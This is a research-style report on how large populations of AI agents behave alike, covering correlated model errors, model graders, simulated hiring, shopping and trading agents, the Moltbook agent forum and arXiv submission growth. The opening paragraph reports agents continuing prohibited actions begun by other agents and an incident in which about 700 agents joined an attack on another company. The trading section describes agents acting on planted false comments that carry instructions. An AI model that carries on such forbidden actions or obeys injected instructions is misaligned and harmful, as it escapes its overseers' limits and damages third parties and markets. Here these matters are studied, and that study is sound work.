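An agent that rarely breaks rules on its own may still continue a violation that another agent started. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, after the July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company. They built 20 workplace scenarios and tested four model configurations. Agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of cases on normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they inherited another agent's unsafe work in progress. The rates for inherited work were 5 to 45 percentage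 points higher than when someone directly asked the agents to cause the same harm.

A safety test that only presents harmful requests would therefore underestimate the risk that arises when agents hand work to each other. Wu and colleagues produced the unsafe work using a model whose refusals they had weakened, and they did not test whether the second agent would pass the violation on to a third.

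## Experiments on markets and hiring when many parties use the same model

Agents that run on the same model can also make the same mistake without communicating. Using models from different providers protects against this only if those models make different mistakes.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

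Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both missed a question. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average pair did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

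Chance is a weak baseline, because multiple-choice questions usually include a tempting wrong answer that students would also tend to choose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Their figures show that models' errors are far from independent, but don't separate the overlap due to the models from the overlap due to the questions.

A regression on all the pairs shows what goes with more agreement:

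| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy from different companies | 40% | 60% |
| Extra if the same company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Extra if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Extra if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

More accurate models make more similar mistakes in both the HELM and Hugging Face datasets, but the strength of this pattern depends on which models and questions are compared. Accuracy matters far more than a shared company on HELM, but slightly less than a shared company or architecture on Hugging Face.

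Part of the similarity may come from training on human preferences, in which a developer adjusts a model towards the answers people rate highly. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared models with and without this training, and found that the training raised the correlation between agents by 0.24 for a small model and 0.28 for a large one. The study's headline correlation of 0.70 is between agents using the same model, so it is weaker evidence about why different companies' models converge.

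Forecasts of real events show even more overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) put 568 questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The three models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters by the formula for effective opinions given earlier. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters. A fair comparison would need people to answer the same 568 questions, because the human range comes from earlier research and a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

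An average over pairs can also hide the most important cases, where every model is wrong. In a pool of 15 frontier models, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found a mean pairwise error correlation of 0.46. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%, far more than expected from that correlation, and the gap remained when the pool had only one model per provider. No vote among the 15 could have produced the right answer to those questions. Because the count is small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 5%.

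*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. But the same two brands correlated at 0.74 in the forecasting study. Provider names are a poor guide to overlap, so an organisation that wants a second opinion would have to measure it on its own kind of task.

### When one model marks another's work

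Developers often use one model to grade others because human grading is slow. Without an answer key, the grading model can only compare an answer with its own, so it accepts any mistake it would have made.

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60 (these figures are invented). The weaker model is right on 58 of the judge's 80 and on 2 of the other 20, so both are wrong on 18. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 18, the judge accepts about 11 wrong answers because they match its own. It also rejects the 2 right answers to questions it got wrong, so it scores the weaker model's accuracy at 69% instead of 60%. If their wrong answers matched only a third of the time, the score would be 64%.

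Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real model judges on HELM. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed itself. A company that uses a second model to check its agents runs the same risk, and choosing a model from another provider reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

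### Simulated hiring

Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against 30 real job descriptions. They then simulated up to 20 employers with the same vacancy, each interviewing the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest.

If the employers ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰ of them, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and 75% would get none. When all the employers used models from one company, or used only the newest model from each company, somewhat more applicants got no interview than with the random mix, but far fewer than with a single shared model.

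Random ranking ignores merit, so some of that 20% may have been unsuitable for the job. Getting an interview also doesn't guarantee getting hired. The researchers therefore ran a second simulation in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs and each employer could hire only one person. Sharing a model can't change how many people are hired in such a market, but it changes who is hired and by which employer.

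When all employers used one model, the applicants who were hired got jobs nearer the top of their own preference lists, because the people the model ranked highly had their pick of employers. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. If employers ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to all 30 employers was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely if employers shared a model.

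The researchers measured how often the applicants they had rated best found jobs. By that measure, employers did worst when they all used a single, randomly chosen model and best when they used the newest model from each company. The newest models' errors overlapped more than those of a random mix of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan had proved that the opposite can also happen.

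*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) followed real people who applied to several employers that used algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. Some employers shared an algorithm, so an applicant rejected by one was automatically rejected by another. An applicant would have needed to apply to 25 employers to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

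The study contrasts this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, where applicants failed everywhere about as often as they would if each company decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because those applicants were fictitious and had similar qualifications, while real applicants differ in merit and may fail everywhere for that reason. The finding about automatic rejections does not depend on this comparison. But pymetrics sells purpose-built screening algorithms, so the figure of 25 applications does not show how large the effect would be with language models.

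Shared errors can also affect some groups more than others. Human employers vary widely in how much they discriminate, so a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that language models' biases are correlated and that, as a result, some groups are excluded by every employer more often than others.

### A shop with eight watches

Hiring models usually rank people for someone else to interview, but a shopping agent can complete the purchase itself. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to test what such agents buy when users leave the choice to them.

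The shop's page showed eight products in two rows of four, taken from Amazon listings, with their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. The researchers gave an agent a screenshot and told it to choose a good fitness watch for a typical person. The agent explained its reasons and put one product in the basket. The researchers then shuffled the positions and repeated the trial, and did the same for seven other kinds of product, from staplers to washing machines.

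From the same eight watches, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. Among the staplers, Amazon Basics and Arrow got no sales. A brand with no sales in this test would lose every customer who let these models choose without further instructions.

To find out what drove the choices, Allouah and colleagues randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts, positions and promotional labels in 500 versions of each page. They then fitted a choice model that scores each product by adding up points for its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a fixed amount for everything else about it. The higher a product's score compared with the other seven, the more likely the agent is to pick it. Each extra point multiplies the product's odds by about 2.7.

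Amazon-style "Overall Pick" labels, for example, were worth 1.06 points to Claude Sonnet 4, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. If the agent chooses a watch 10% of the time, the odds are 1 to 9. With the label they become 2.9 to 9, or a 24% chance. The same calculation gives the following chances for a product that starts at 10%:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
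| Gains an "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |

GPT-4.1 favoured the far-left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right half of the page. Position still affected the models' choices when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, and telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude or GPT-4.1.

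### A model update as a shock to demand

While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. They reran the experiment with the same products at the same prices. The Fitbit Versa's share of choices fell by 25.1 percentage points, and a Kenmore washing machine's fell by 25.6. A different lamp and a different toilet paper became the most popular in their categories.

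The update also reversed which row Gemini favoured. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, but in the official release, moving a product to the top row raised its odds of being chosen by about 80%. Gemini's preference for the top row grew further between early August and late September 2025, with no announced version change. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 stayed stable over the same weeks.

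In a made-up example, people buy 100,000 fitness watches a month, and AI agents make 20% of those purchases. One model handles half of the agents' purchases, or 10,000 a month. That model picks a certain watch 30% of the time, and all other buyers pick that watch 10% of the time, so its seller sells 3,000 + 9,000 = 12,000 watches a month.

Now the provider updates the model, and the watch's share of purchases by the model's agents falls by 25.1 points, as the Fitbit Versa's did. Those agents buy 490 watches instead of 3,000, and total sales fall to 9,490. The seller loses 21% of its sales, although nine-tenths of the market behaves as before. The watch's share of the whole market falls by 0.2 × 0.5 × 25.1, or 2.5 percentage points. This drop would happen in a day if every shopping service used an alias that always points to the newest version, and more gradually if some stayed on a fixed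 version.

### Sellers who write for the model

Sellers can also cause such shifts. Allouah and colleagues picked one product in each category at random and gave its details, a screenshot of the page and the competitors' sales to a second AI agent, which proposed a new product title. They told the agent not to invent features. After this single rewrite, the product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

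Results varied widely around the averages. In three-quarters of cases the rewrite made no significant difference, but a few products gained more than 15 points. One mousepad's new title added the word "large" and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" towards the front. It gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, whose sales data the rewriting agent had seen, but only 5.3 with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini. A title tailored to one model may have little effect on another, so a seller gains most from tailoring when a single model does most of the buying.

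Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more agents will pay for a product when one sentence is added to its listing. They offered agents two matched products, added a claim such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one, and raised its price until the agents chose it only half the time. In 113,472 trials, mostly on older models such as GPT-4o, six kinds of wording won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal. Yet some offset a price increase of only 1.6%, while others offset 21.4%. A test that recorded only which product agents chose at equal prices would have missed most of that difference.

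### Do newer models shop the same way?

The figures from the mock shop describe models from 2025 and will probably change with newer ones, but the general findings have held up. A later poster by the same team (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*) extended the experiments to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Like the earlier models, these differed in what they bought and where on the page they looked, and they were more likely to choose products endorsed by the platform and less likely to choose sponsored ones. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, likewise found that agents' purchases shift substantially and predictably when researchers alter the product page.

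The closest thing to a replication with the frontier models of autumn 2026 is a test by the technology newsletter Latent Space. It asked seven models with web search what they would recommend in 161 categories, mostly software and business services, and worded each question six ways. All seven had the same first choice in 28 categories, or 17%. Recommendations often changed between successive generations of a company's models, as they had with Gemini. Models also tended to recommend their own maker's coding agent.

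OpenAI's Astra was much less likely than its predecessor, Sol, to change its answer when the newsletter Latent Space lightly reworded its survey question. This consistency is convenient for each user, but it concentrates demand across many users because small differences in how they ask no longer spread out their purchases. Latent Space ran the survey partly to improve its own standing in models' recommendations, and the survey recorded advice rather than purchases. No published study has repeated the full shop experiment on these models.

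### Simulated trading

In a simulated financial market, researchers can set an asset's true value and measure how far the price strays from it, whereas in a shop there is no right answer to compare an agent's choice with. Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that prices in a large market stay informative when agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but may stop reflecting what people want if agents err in the same direction.

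In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a preprint of 3 September 2026, Ross, So and colleagues tested whether language models share biases when they trade. They gave seven models 64 situations that differed in the gap between price and true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. For each model, they subtracted the part of its trades that the gap explained, then measured how similar the remainders were across models.

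The more capable two models were, the more closely their remainders matched. Capability and whether the models shared a provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in how closely pairs matched, depending on the measure of capability, but sharing a provider made no detectable difference. Averaging many models could reduce the variance of the remainder from 0.021 to no lower than 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' remainders.

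Two features of the test weaken the link to risk. First, the remainder includes sensible reactions to news as well as mistakes, so capable models may match partly because they interpret the same news correctly. Second, a weak model that answers erratically will correlate poorly with every other model. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, which is weak evidence for a general trend.

Ross and colleagues then built a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random. The others were agents that received a noisy estimate of the true value, and all the agents in a run used the same model. The larger the agents' share, the closer the price stayed to the true value. In markets with only agents, the average gap between the two was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet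 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it placed smaller orders in response to a gap.

In the last experiment, every agent also read eight comments each round. With neutral comments, agents still kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did, although prices became more volatile as the agents' share grew. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. When the true value rose to 120 and the price was still near 100, an agent that believed the comments estimated the value at below 100 and sold.

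When the comments contained false claims, the average gap grew as more agents traded, and in markets made up entirely of agents it was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. Mixing providers would probably not have helped much, since every agent read the same false claims.

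The experiment shows clearly that agents can stabilise a market when they have good information and destabilise it when they have bad information. It is less clear that better models make the problem worse. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the simulation never varied how alike the traders were, and three models are too few to establish a trend. The false comments also included an instruction, so the result partly measures whether the models follow instructions. In a real market, a trader who distrusted the comments could profit by buying the underpriced asset, which would push its price back up, but the simulation had no such trader.

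### What real buyers, rivals and reviewers would change

Most people would tell a shopping agent more than the type of product they want. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to put price first and ignore position, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of being chosen by 81% to 165%, depending on the model, compared with about 20% under the original instructions. The "Overall Pick" label had much less effect, though position still had some. A model's own tendencies therefore matter most when users give the least instruction. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) suggest in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that detailed user profiles could make agents' demand more varied, but note that models follow unusual preferences less reliably. If so, people with uncommon tastes would benefit least from personalisation.

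Competition between models should also soften the effects of habits that differ between them. Claude, GPT and Gemini chose different watches, so a market that uses all three spreads its sales more widely than one that uses only the model with the most concentrated choices. Providers also rarely update on the same day. Competition does little, however, about errors that the models share or a false report that reaches all of them.

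A person who checks the agent's choice could catch some mistakes, but *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) notes that the mock shop omits this check by treating the agent as the final decision maker. The value of a check depends on what the reviewer sees. A shopper choosing among three staplers suggested by an agent can reject a bad one but won't notice one the agent left out. Similarly, a recruiter who reads only the top quarter of applications can't reconsider anyone ranked lower.

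Finally, sellers would adapt. In the mock shop, only one of the eight sellers rewrote its title, so its gain is probably larger than it would be if all eight had used the same kind of help. Buecheler and colleagues describe earlier research on web pages written to manipulate AI search assistants, which found something like a prisoner's dilemma in which each seller gains by manipulating the assistant, but the assistant recommends every product less often as more sellers do it. A seller that lost sales after a model update might win them back by competing in the same way, provided it notices the change and can work out what makes the new model choose a product.

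## Observation of a large agent population: Moltbook

In the earlier experiments, researchers chose the models, wrote the instructions and decided what each agent could see. On Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, they could observe a much larger population that thousands of other people had set up. The forum opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit. Agents post in communities on particular topics, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. An agent's karma score reflects the votes it has received. People may read the forum but are not supposed to write on it.

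Within days, Moltbook's agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Researchers were also interested in the site's scale. It had tens of thousands of agents and no experimenter in charge, compared with 25 agents in a well-known simulated society from 2023.

### How an agent joins and posts

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. The owner chooses the model and can describe the agent's personality in a text file. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how these agents join Moltbook and take part. The owner installs Moltbook's skill, the agent registers with a single request, and the owner confirms by email and with a post on X. The skill adds Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", a list of tasks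 that OpenClaw works through every 30 minutes by default. Each time it checks Moltbook, the agent downloads a further instruction file from the site's server and follows its steps, such as reading the feed, commenting and perhaps writing a post.

Moltbook's operators can therefore change behaviour across the forum by editing one file, whatever models the agents run on. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to date six changes, then compared activity before and after each one. When new rules limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March, a new version included an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616.

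These comparisons have no control group, and a server can enforce a limit regardless of what the agents do. Agents also did not follow every new step. The March version made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the post's author took part stayed at about 13% over the next four days.

### Patterns shared with human forums

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia assembled the largest dataset for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). It contains 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments by 184,909 active agents, from 27 January to 6 October 2026. Moltbook had reported 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 soon after launch and later fell by more than 90%. About half of the stored comments were spam on 0.8% of posts, which the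 researchers excluded.

Several patterns on Moltbook resembled those on human forums. A few posts drew huge discussions while most drew little, and a few communities received most of the posts. The number of direct replies to a post grew in proportion to the whole discussion, as on Reddit. Interest in a post also faded much as it does on Twitter, though somewhat faster. Relative to the responses it already has, a ten-hour-old post on Twitter gains new ones at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, compared with about a seventeenth on Moltbook, based on a fitted curve.

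Upvotes were the main exception. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has roughly ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including downvotes and the author's standing. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that the heartbeat file included commenting as a step from early on but added upvoting only in March. This could explain why upvotes were scarce, but not why they were scarcer relative to comments in large discussions.

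De Marzo and colleagues attribute the shared patterns to agents' tendency to follow majorities and gravitate to popular content. The forum's design could produce some of these patterns without that tendency, because a feed that ranks posts by score directs every reader, human or agent, to the same few posts.

### Do upvotes and conversations change what agents write?

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tests whether taking part in Moltbook changes an agent, using 290,251 posts from the site's launch to 8 February. The researchers converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

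Researchers tested the effect of upvotes by dividing each agent's posts into successive groups of ten and checking whether each group moved closer to the best-rated posts in the previous group and away from the worst-rated. Repeating the calculation with shuffled ratings gave almost the same results. To test the effect of conversation, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer to the post the agent had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

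In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 148,335 agents over Moltbook's first month and concluded that the agents respond strongly to upvotes. For each agent, the researchers calculated what share of its posts came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60% for agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% for those with little.

Part of that decline is probably because agents with little karma have few posts. If the top post falls at random among an agent's *n* posts, the average share that comes later is (*n* − 1)/(2*n*), which is 33% for three posts and almost 50% for a hundred. Agents with little karma would therefore have a lower share even if upvotes had no effect. The 60% figure is harder to explain this way, but commenting on the forum peaked in early February, so an agent's early posts may have had the largest audience.

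Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that matched their stated personality less closely after their most upvoted post. But agents drifted from their stated personalities over time, and automated posts for minting a crypto token made up 57% of the dataset. An agent that began minting after its top post would appear to have changed its personality because of the votes. Feng and colleagues report no comparison with shuffled votes for either result, so Li and colleagues' test is stronger evidence about the content of posts, though it does not rule out that upvotes make agents post more often.

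### Community norms and hostility

Feng and colleagues looked for norms in 189 communities with at least 100 posts. They grouped similar posts and asked a language model whether each group followed a clear convention. In 130 communities (69%), at least one group did. When token-minting posts flooded the forum, agents complained in 305 of the 886 posts that discussed the flood.

The complaints show that agents respond to what they read. The recurring formats are weaker evidence that agents learn norms from each other, because one busy account or a shared instruction can also fill a community with similar posts. The communities are also not very distinct. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of communities with at least ten posts covered nearly every topic, and that the community named after chess covered every topic except chess. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that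 Moltbook's communities differ less from each other than Reddit's do.

Hostility clusters within threads. In Feng and colleagues' data, 13.7% of comments were hostile when the post was hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. One agent may have provoked another, but a provocative topic could also have drawn hostility from each agent separately. A few accounts may be responsible for much of the pattern, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten accounts posted roughly a fifth of all toxic, manipulative or malicious content.

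The hostility seldom spreads far. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) studied almost 2.9 million posts and found that negative ones attract many more replies than others. Most of those replies are neutral, however, and there is little sign that negativity spreads from one day to the next. Feng and colleagues also found that most replies to hostile posts are not hostile.

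### Many comments, few conversations

Most agents comment without starting an exchange. *Interaction Theater* (2026) found that 95% of 3.5 million comments answered a post directly and only 5% answered another comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of authors whose posts drew comments never commented in their own threads. They also found that only 3.3% of the links between agents were mutual, meaning each had commented on the other, compared with the 30% to 60% they cite for human online communities.

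According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, 86% of threads had no replies to any comment. De Marzo and colleagues found that this was true of only 13% of discussions with 25 or more comments. The two results largely describe different threads, since a typical thread on Moltbook has only two commenters. Zerhoudi and colleagues' software also missed some nested replies. Conversations on Moltbook are shallow, but the larger ones usually contain some back-and-forth.

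Activity and attention are highly concentrated. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found that 1% of agents produced 47.7% of the content, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 1% received 43.5% of the upvotes on posts. Yet Li and colleagues found no lasting leaders. They ranked agents each day by how much attention they received from other prominent agents, and the names at the top kept changing. They also posted 45 requests for recommendations of influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid recommendations. Their data cover less than two weeks, so they can't show whether leaders emerge later.

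An agent can copy a post without replying to it, so a low number of replies does not mean that agents have little influence on each other. Li and colleagues' test of commenting would miss such copying because it covers only posts an agent commented on.

### How much of it was people?

In a separate study, *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) asked how much of this activity came from the agents rather than from people. Outsiders could easily interfere because an unsecured database let them post under any agent's name until the operators took the forum offline on 31 January. Another investigator found that several of the most widely shared screenshots could be traced to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

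An agent that posts only at its scheduled heartbeat checks should leave fairly regular gaps between posts, while a person who prompts it at odd moments makes the gaps irregular. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours give 0.16, while gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours have the same mean but give 1.5. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

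Only 9,838 of 55,932 agents had written the five posts needed for this calculation. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li looked for the first post on each of six themes behind the viral stories. The agents that started the talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all had irregular timing. The first hostile post about humanity came from an agent in the middle range. Li could not classify the timing of the agents that introduced the phrase "my human" and claims of a secret language.

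None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this could be due to chance. Only 15.3% of classifiable agents counted as autonomous, so four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 51%).

Li tested the method mainly against the outage, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the forum returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Hostile posts about humanity fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of all posts, which Li takes as a sign that these posts had depended on people.

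Li's account of the outage is inconsistent, however. Li gives its length as 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. A 44-hour outage would have ended on 2 February, and Li and colleagues' data include 163,976 interactions from that day. If the forum returned then, Li's "first six hours" began a day late. Elsewhere, Li writes that the autonomous agents resumed first. In a closing note, Li says that the paper was written under extreme time pressure with heavy use of AI tools and may still contain errors.

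Irregular timing also has causes other than human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest long-running agents had irregular timing, although many acted less than a minute apart, far too fast for a person. Moltbook changed the recommended interval between checks from about four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's study period. A hypothetical agent that posted at every check for five days on each schedule would score 1.24 and count as human-influenced, even though no human was involved.

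The method can also err in the other direction, because the timing of a post doesn't show who chose its subject. If an owner writes "preach Crustafarianism" into an agent's personality file and never intervenes again, the agent will post on schedule and count as autonomous. Li found almost no relationship between timing and other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language.

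Li's clearest evidence of human control comes from four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments collected in the first part of the study, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. This suggests that one person was running a script, though someone who saw only the comments could have mistaken the pattern for agents flocking to the same posts.

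The viral stories are poor evidence of emergent behaviour, which arises from the agents' interaction without anyone planning it. People had the means and the motive to stage the stories, and nobody can show that they did not. Li's stronger conclusion, that the stories were overwhelmingly human-driven, is plausible but unproven.

### Why similar posts have several explanations

Before the outage, the phrase "my human" appeared in 17.2% of Moltbook's content. Each agent could have started using it without reading another agent's posts, because Moltbook's own skill file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". The phrase may therefore not have spread between agents, although it looks like slang they picked up from each other.

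Other common subjects, such as memory and identity, could also come from a shared model, from owners' instructions or from agents copying each other, and the public text could look the same in each case.

Researchers lack most of the data they would need to tell these causes apart. The agents run on several companies' models, but according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), their configuration files stay on private machines. The profile data in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 175,886 agents, does not list a model. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents name one in their profile. Of these, 89% name Claude, but the group is too small and self-selected to show which models the rest use. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) reports that observers cannot tell from the forum whether a person is directing an agent. In that study's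 data from the first 12 days, 32.9% of posts were duplicates, which could come from one person's script or from many agents.

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that comments had an average similarity of 0.321 on Moltbook, compared with 0.225 among people on Reddit and 0.458 in a simulation in which one model wrote everything. A mixture of models with some shared habits could produce the intermediate figure, but so could copying or a narrow range of topics, so the similarity of comments is not enough to identify the cause. Individual agents also write distinctively. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, a program identified the author of a text 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit, possibly because each agent works from fixed instructions.

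Li and colleagues suggest that an agent's model or initial prompt determines how its posts develop. They found evidence against two kinds of influence, but could not test this explanation directly because they had no data on models or prompts.

### What data on each agent's model would allow

If researchers knew each agent's model, they could compare pairs of agents in four groups. In this invented example, higher numbers mean more similar posts:

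| | Neither read the other | One read the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Different models** | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| **Same model** | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Sharing a model adds 0.12 and reading adds 0.05. Without the model names, researchers could compare only the columns. Suppose that agents on the same model tend to read each other because they like the same topics, so that 80% of the pairs in the right-hand column and 20% in the left-hand column share a model. The right-hand column would then average 0.346 and the left-hand column 0.224, so reading would appear to add 0.12, more than twice its real effect.

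Knowing which model each agent uses would also let researchers learn from model updates. When a provider replaces a model, the agents that use it may change immediately. If agents on other models later changed in the same way, but only those that had read the first group's posts, influence would be the most likely cause.

Knowing which model each agent runs on would not be enough to rule out other causes of similar behavior. Two agents on the same model may also have similar instructions, and agents partly choose what they read. Researchers would also need each agent's instructions, a log of what it read and a record of when its owner intervened. They could then rerun an agent on the same page with the other agents' comments removed. Moltbook could also randomize which posts each agent sees.

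A record from a different site shows how much even some of this information helps. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a small public wiki, and used it to share answers. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, could reconstruct what was on each page before an agent wrote there. They studied 17 cases in which agents had a choice between two forms, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a test. The probability that an agent wrote form A was close to

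*P* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *s*

Here *s* is form A's share of the uses already on the page, *a* is the chance of writing A when the page shows only B, and *b* is the chance of writing B when it shows only A. The sum *a* + *b* therefore measures the agents' own habits, and the remainder, 1 − *a* − *b*, measures copying. The sum averaged 0.09 for terms invented on the wiki and 0.28 for conventions such as capitalization and number format, where models already have habits.

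This separation is still incomplete. The wiki's logs show what an agent could have read but not whether it read it. Agents working on the same test question also tended to write on the same page, so some of their shared wording may come from the question. The question is a less plausible source for the invented terms, which an agent would be unlikely to use without seeing them first.

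## What institutions have recorded and warned about

Courts, journals and regulators, unlike Moltbook, deal mainly with people, and they notice language models chiefly through what those people send them. A widely used model can increase the volume of what an institution receives, make the texts more alike, or leave the institution dependent on one supplier. Counting submissions measures only volume, since a thousand extra papers may all be different. Researchers have to compare texts with each other to see whether they are becoming more alike, and they have to know which model each user relies on to measure dependence. Most published measurements concern volume or the share of text that models write. For financial markets, the Bank of England has mainly warned about what could happen.

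### Twice as many papers in two years

arXiv is a website where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a statement on arXiv's own blog, reported 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

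On 1 October arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while it improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, whereas growth that doubles submissions in two years averages 2.9% a month. There was therefore no sign of a slowdown in October, although one month of data can't show what would have happened without the cap.

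The science blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit probably has a loophole because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. Four co-authors who take turns can still post eight papers a month. The limit also doesn't affect the many people who post only one or two.

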